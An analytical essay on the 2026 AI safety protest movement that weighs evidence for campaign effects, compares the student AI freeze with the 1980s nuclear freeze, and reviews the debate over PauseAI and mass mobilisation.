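The best evidence that campaigns influence companies would be a reversed decision and a record of why it changed. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits protests by Google's own workers with its withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare. Greg Brockman's withdrawal of $25 million from Leading the Future also followed protests by OpenAI staff. The evidence for protests by outsiders is much weaker, and consists mainly of Demis Hassabis's "I think so". *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons from the campaign against genetically modified crops, doubts that pressure on AI companies will stop development, because they care less about short-term profit than biotech firms did. Given this evidence, Michaël Trazzi's decision to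 aim his marches at Anthropic's employees seems sensible, though nobody has measured the result.

It is hard to separate a campaign's effects on its participants from differences that were there before they joined. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having organising experience and friends who were going, rather than in how strongly they believed in the cause. If students who joined the walkout are still campaigning in 2030, many might have done so without it. A fair test would follow students over time at similar campuses with and without a walkout.

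### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable took the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a model, and Lovely (2026) argues for the comparison in *Freeze AI!*. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg believed most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked only one side to act.

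The idea spread quickly. A freeze proposition won 59% of the vote in Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Later freeze propositions passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes covering about a third of the electorate. Supporters included pacifists, retired admirals, Catholic bishops, labour unions and advocates of balanced budgets.

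The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, but that autumn the Senate rejected the idea and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in the 1984 election. But in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty abolishing all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which went further than a freeze for those weapons. The movement had helped make arms control popular, but Gorbachev had his own reasons to want a deal, and historians still disagree about who deserves the credit.

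| | Nuclear freeze | AI freeze of October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Who would stop** | Both superpowers together | American companies, with nothing in the demand about other countries |
| **What would stop** | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles | "New AI development", with no threshold |
| **Who could agree to it** | Two governments that controlled their own arsenals | Private companies, or a government willing to compel them |
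| **How to check** | Satellites and seismic monitoring could detect much of the activity | Monitoring of chips and data centres, which would have to be set up |
| **Experience of the danger** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No disaster on that scale |
| **Turnout** | About a million at one march | Probably low thousands at most, across about 50 sites |

The students' freeze most resembles the nuclear freeze in its slogan. Both campaigns turned a technical subject into a demand anyone could repeat, and attracted unlikely allies. But Forsberg thought it was essential to bind both sides, which the students' freeze does not do. Trazzi's conditional pause is closer to her proposal. Trippenbach and colleagues add that the anti-nuclear campaigners of the 1980s could appeal to memories of destroyed cities, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

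The precedent is also a reason for campaigners to keep their expectations modest. The freeze movement turned out a million marchers and won a long run of ballot measures, but it did not get the freeze it demanded. If it succeeded, it did so indirectly and several years later, when a new Soviet leader was willing to negotiate.

### Quiet work or a mass movement?

People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether to campaign in public. Those who prefer quiet work can point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act, which Transformer lists as results of that approach. Transformer also describes these gains as fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

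The writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to adopt crude messages and unworkable proposals, and to embarrass serious organisations by association. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that passionate people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm the experts. The October walkout lends some support to these concerns, because many speakers talked about problems a freeze would not fix. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replies that technical people underestimate the public. But she thinks the climate movement held together because its factions shared an overall goal, and that AI campaigners don't share one.

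Some insiders accept part of the criticism. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts in which one of the main complaints about their field was that it was too insular.

PauseAI has the most developed argument for a mass movement. At its conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that politicians have already heard good arguments and now need to see voters who care. It sees its protests as a way to show how many such voters exist. It also thinks the organisation has to be in place before a crisis, because the chance to act may be brief.

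In mid-2026 PauseAI told potential donors that it had built groups in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023, and that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It said that eight members of the European Parliament had attended its conference, that 12 national groups had generated thousands of emails to politicians, and that its German branch had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources could build a large and effective movement within two years.

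These figures measure activity, and PauseAI gave them while asking for money it needed by October. None shows that a politician voted differently. The nearest thing to a policy result is that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, suggested that the EU's code of practice for general models could move towards conditional limits on development.

One critic objected that nobody could judge PauseAI's record without an account of PauseAI US. PauseAI replied that PauseAI US was a separate organisation and promised to say more later. A more basic objection is that protest movements that stay small for many months rarely grow large, so starting early has little value. PauseAI answers that an unexpected event can suddenly bring in many people, and even some sceptics accept that an existing organisation would be useful then.

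After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, there was a rush of sign-ups to PauseAI's British branch. This suggests that PauseAI was right to expect a shock to send people to an organisation that was ready for them. But the crowd at the branch's November march was small by comparison, and the branch has not yet shown that it can turn sign-ups into pressure that politicians feel.

Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. It took 20 years from the founding of that campaign's main committee to the 1807 law banning the trade, and about three more decades to abolish slavery itself. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years would need to succeed much faster.

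The best argument for some kind of public campaign is that the insiders' gains are fragile, since a law that few voters care about is easy to repeal. But campaigners can show public support without street protest, as Encode does through its alliance of parents, actors and conservatives against preemption.

### Why protest can't take the credit for 2026

Americans became more worried about AI while AI protests were growing, but the timing suggests that protest was a minor cause at most. Pew had recorded a steep rise in young adults' concern by June 2026. By that spring, according to an NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters on balance viewed AI even less favourably than the immigration agency ICE. No AI safety march had yet drawn more than a few hundred people.

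The break-in at Hugging Face, the petition by AI company employees and Coxon's resignation followed. Coxon's post alone reached far more people than any march. Protesters may have influenced the insiders who spoke out, since Stop the AI Race had marched to their offices, but there is no evidence that they did.

Concern can also produce protest, as Berglund and colleagues point out, so a simple comparison of the two can exaggerate the effect of protest. As the German strikes spread during 2019, the share of Germans who named the environment as a pressing issue rose from about 10% to almost 60%. The protests accounted for only about 7% of the Greens' gains, although that figure measures votes rather than concern.

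Researchers could still try to measure the October walkout's effect by comparing opinion near the sites with opinion near similar campuses, before and after 20 October, and by using local rain that day, as the German team did. They would need a very large sample. Two ordinary polls of 2,500 people can differ by almost three points by chance, so they would not detect an effect as large as the 1.2 points in Germany.
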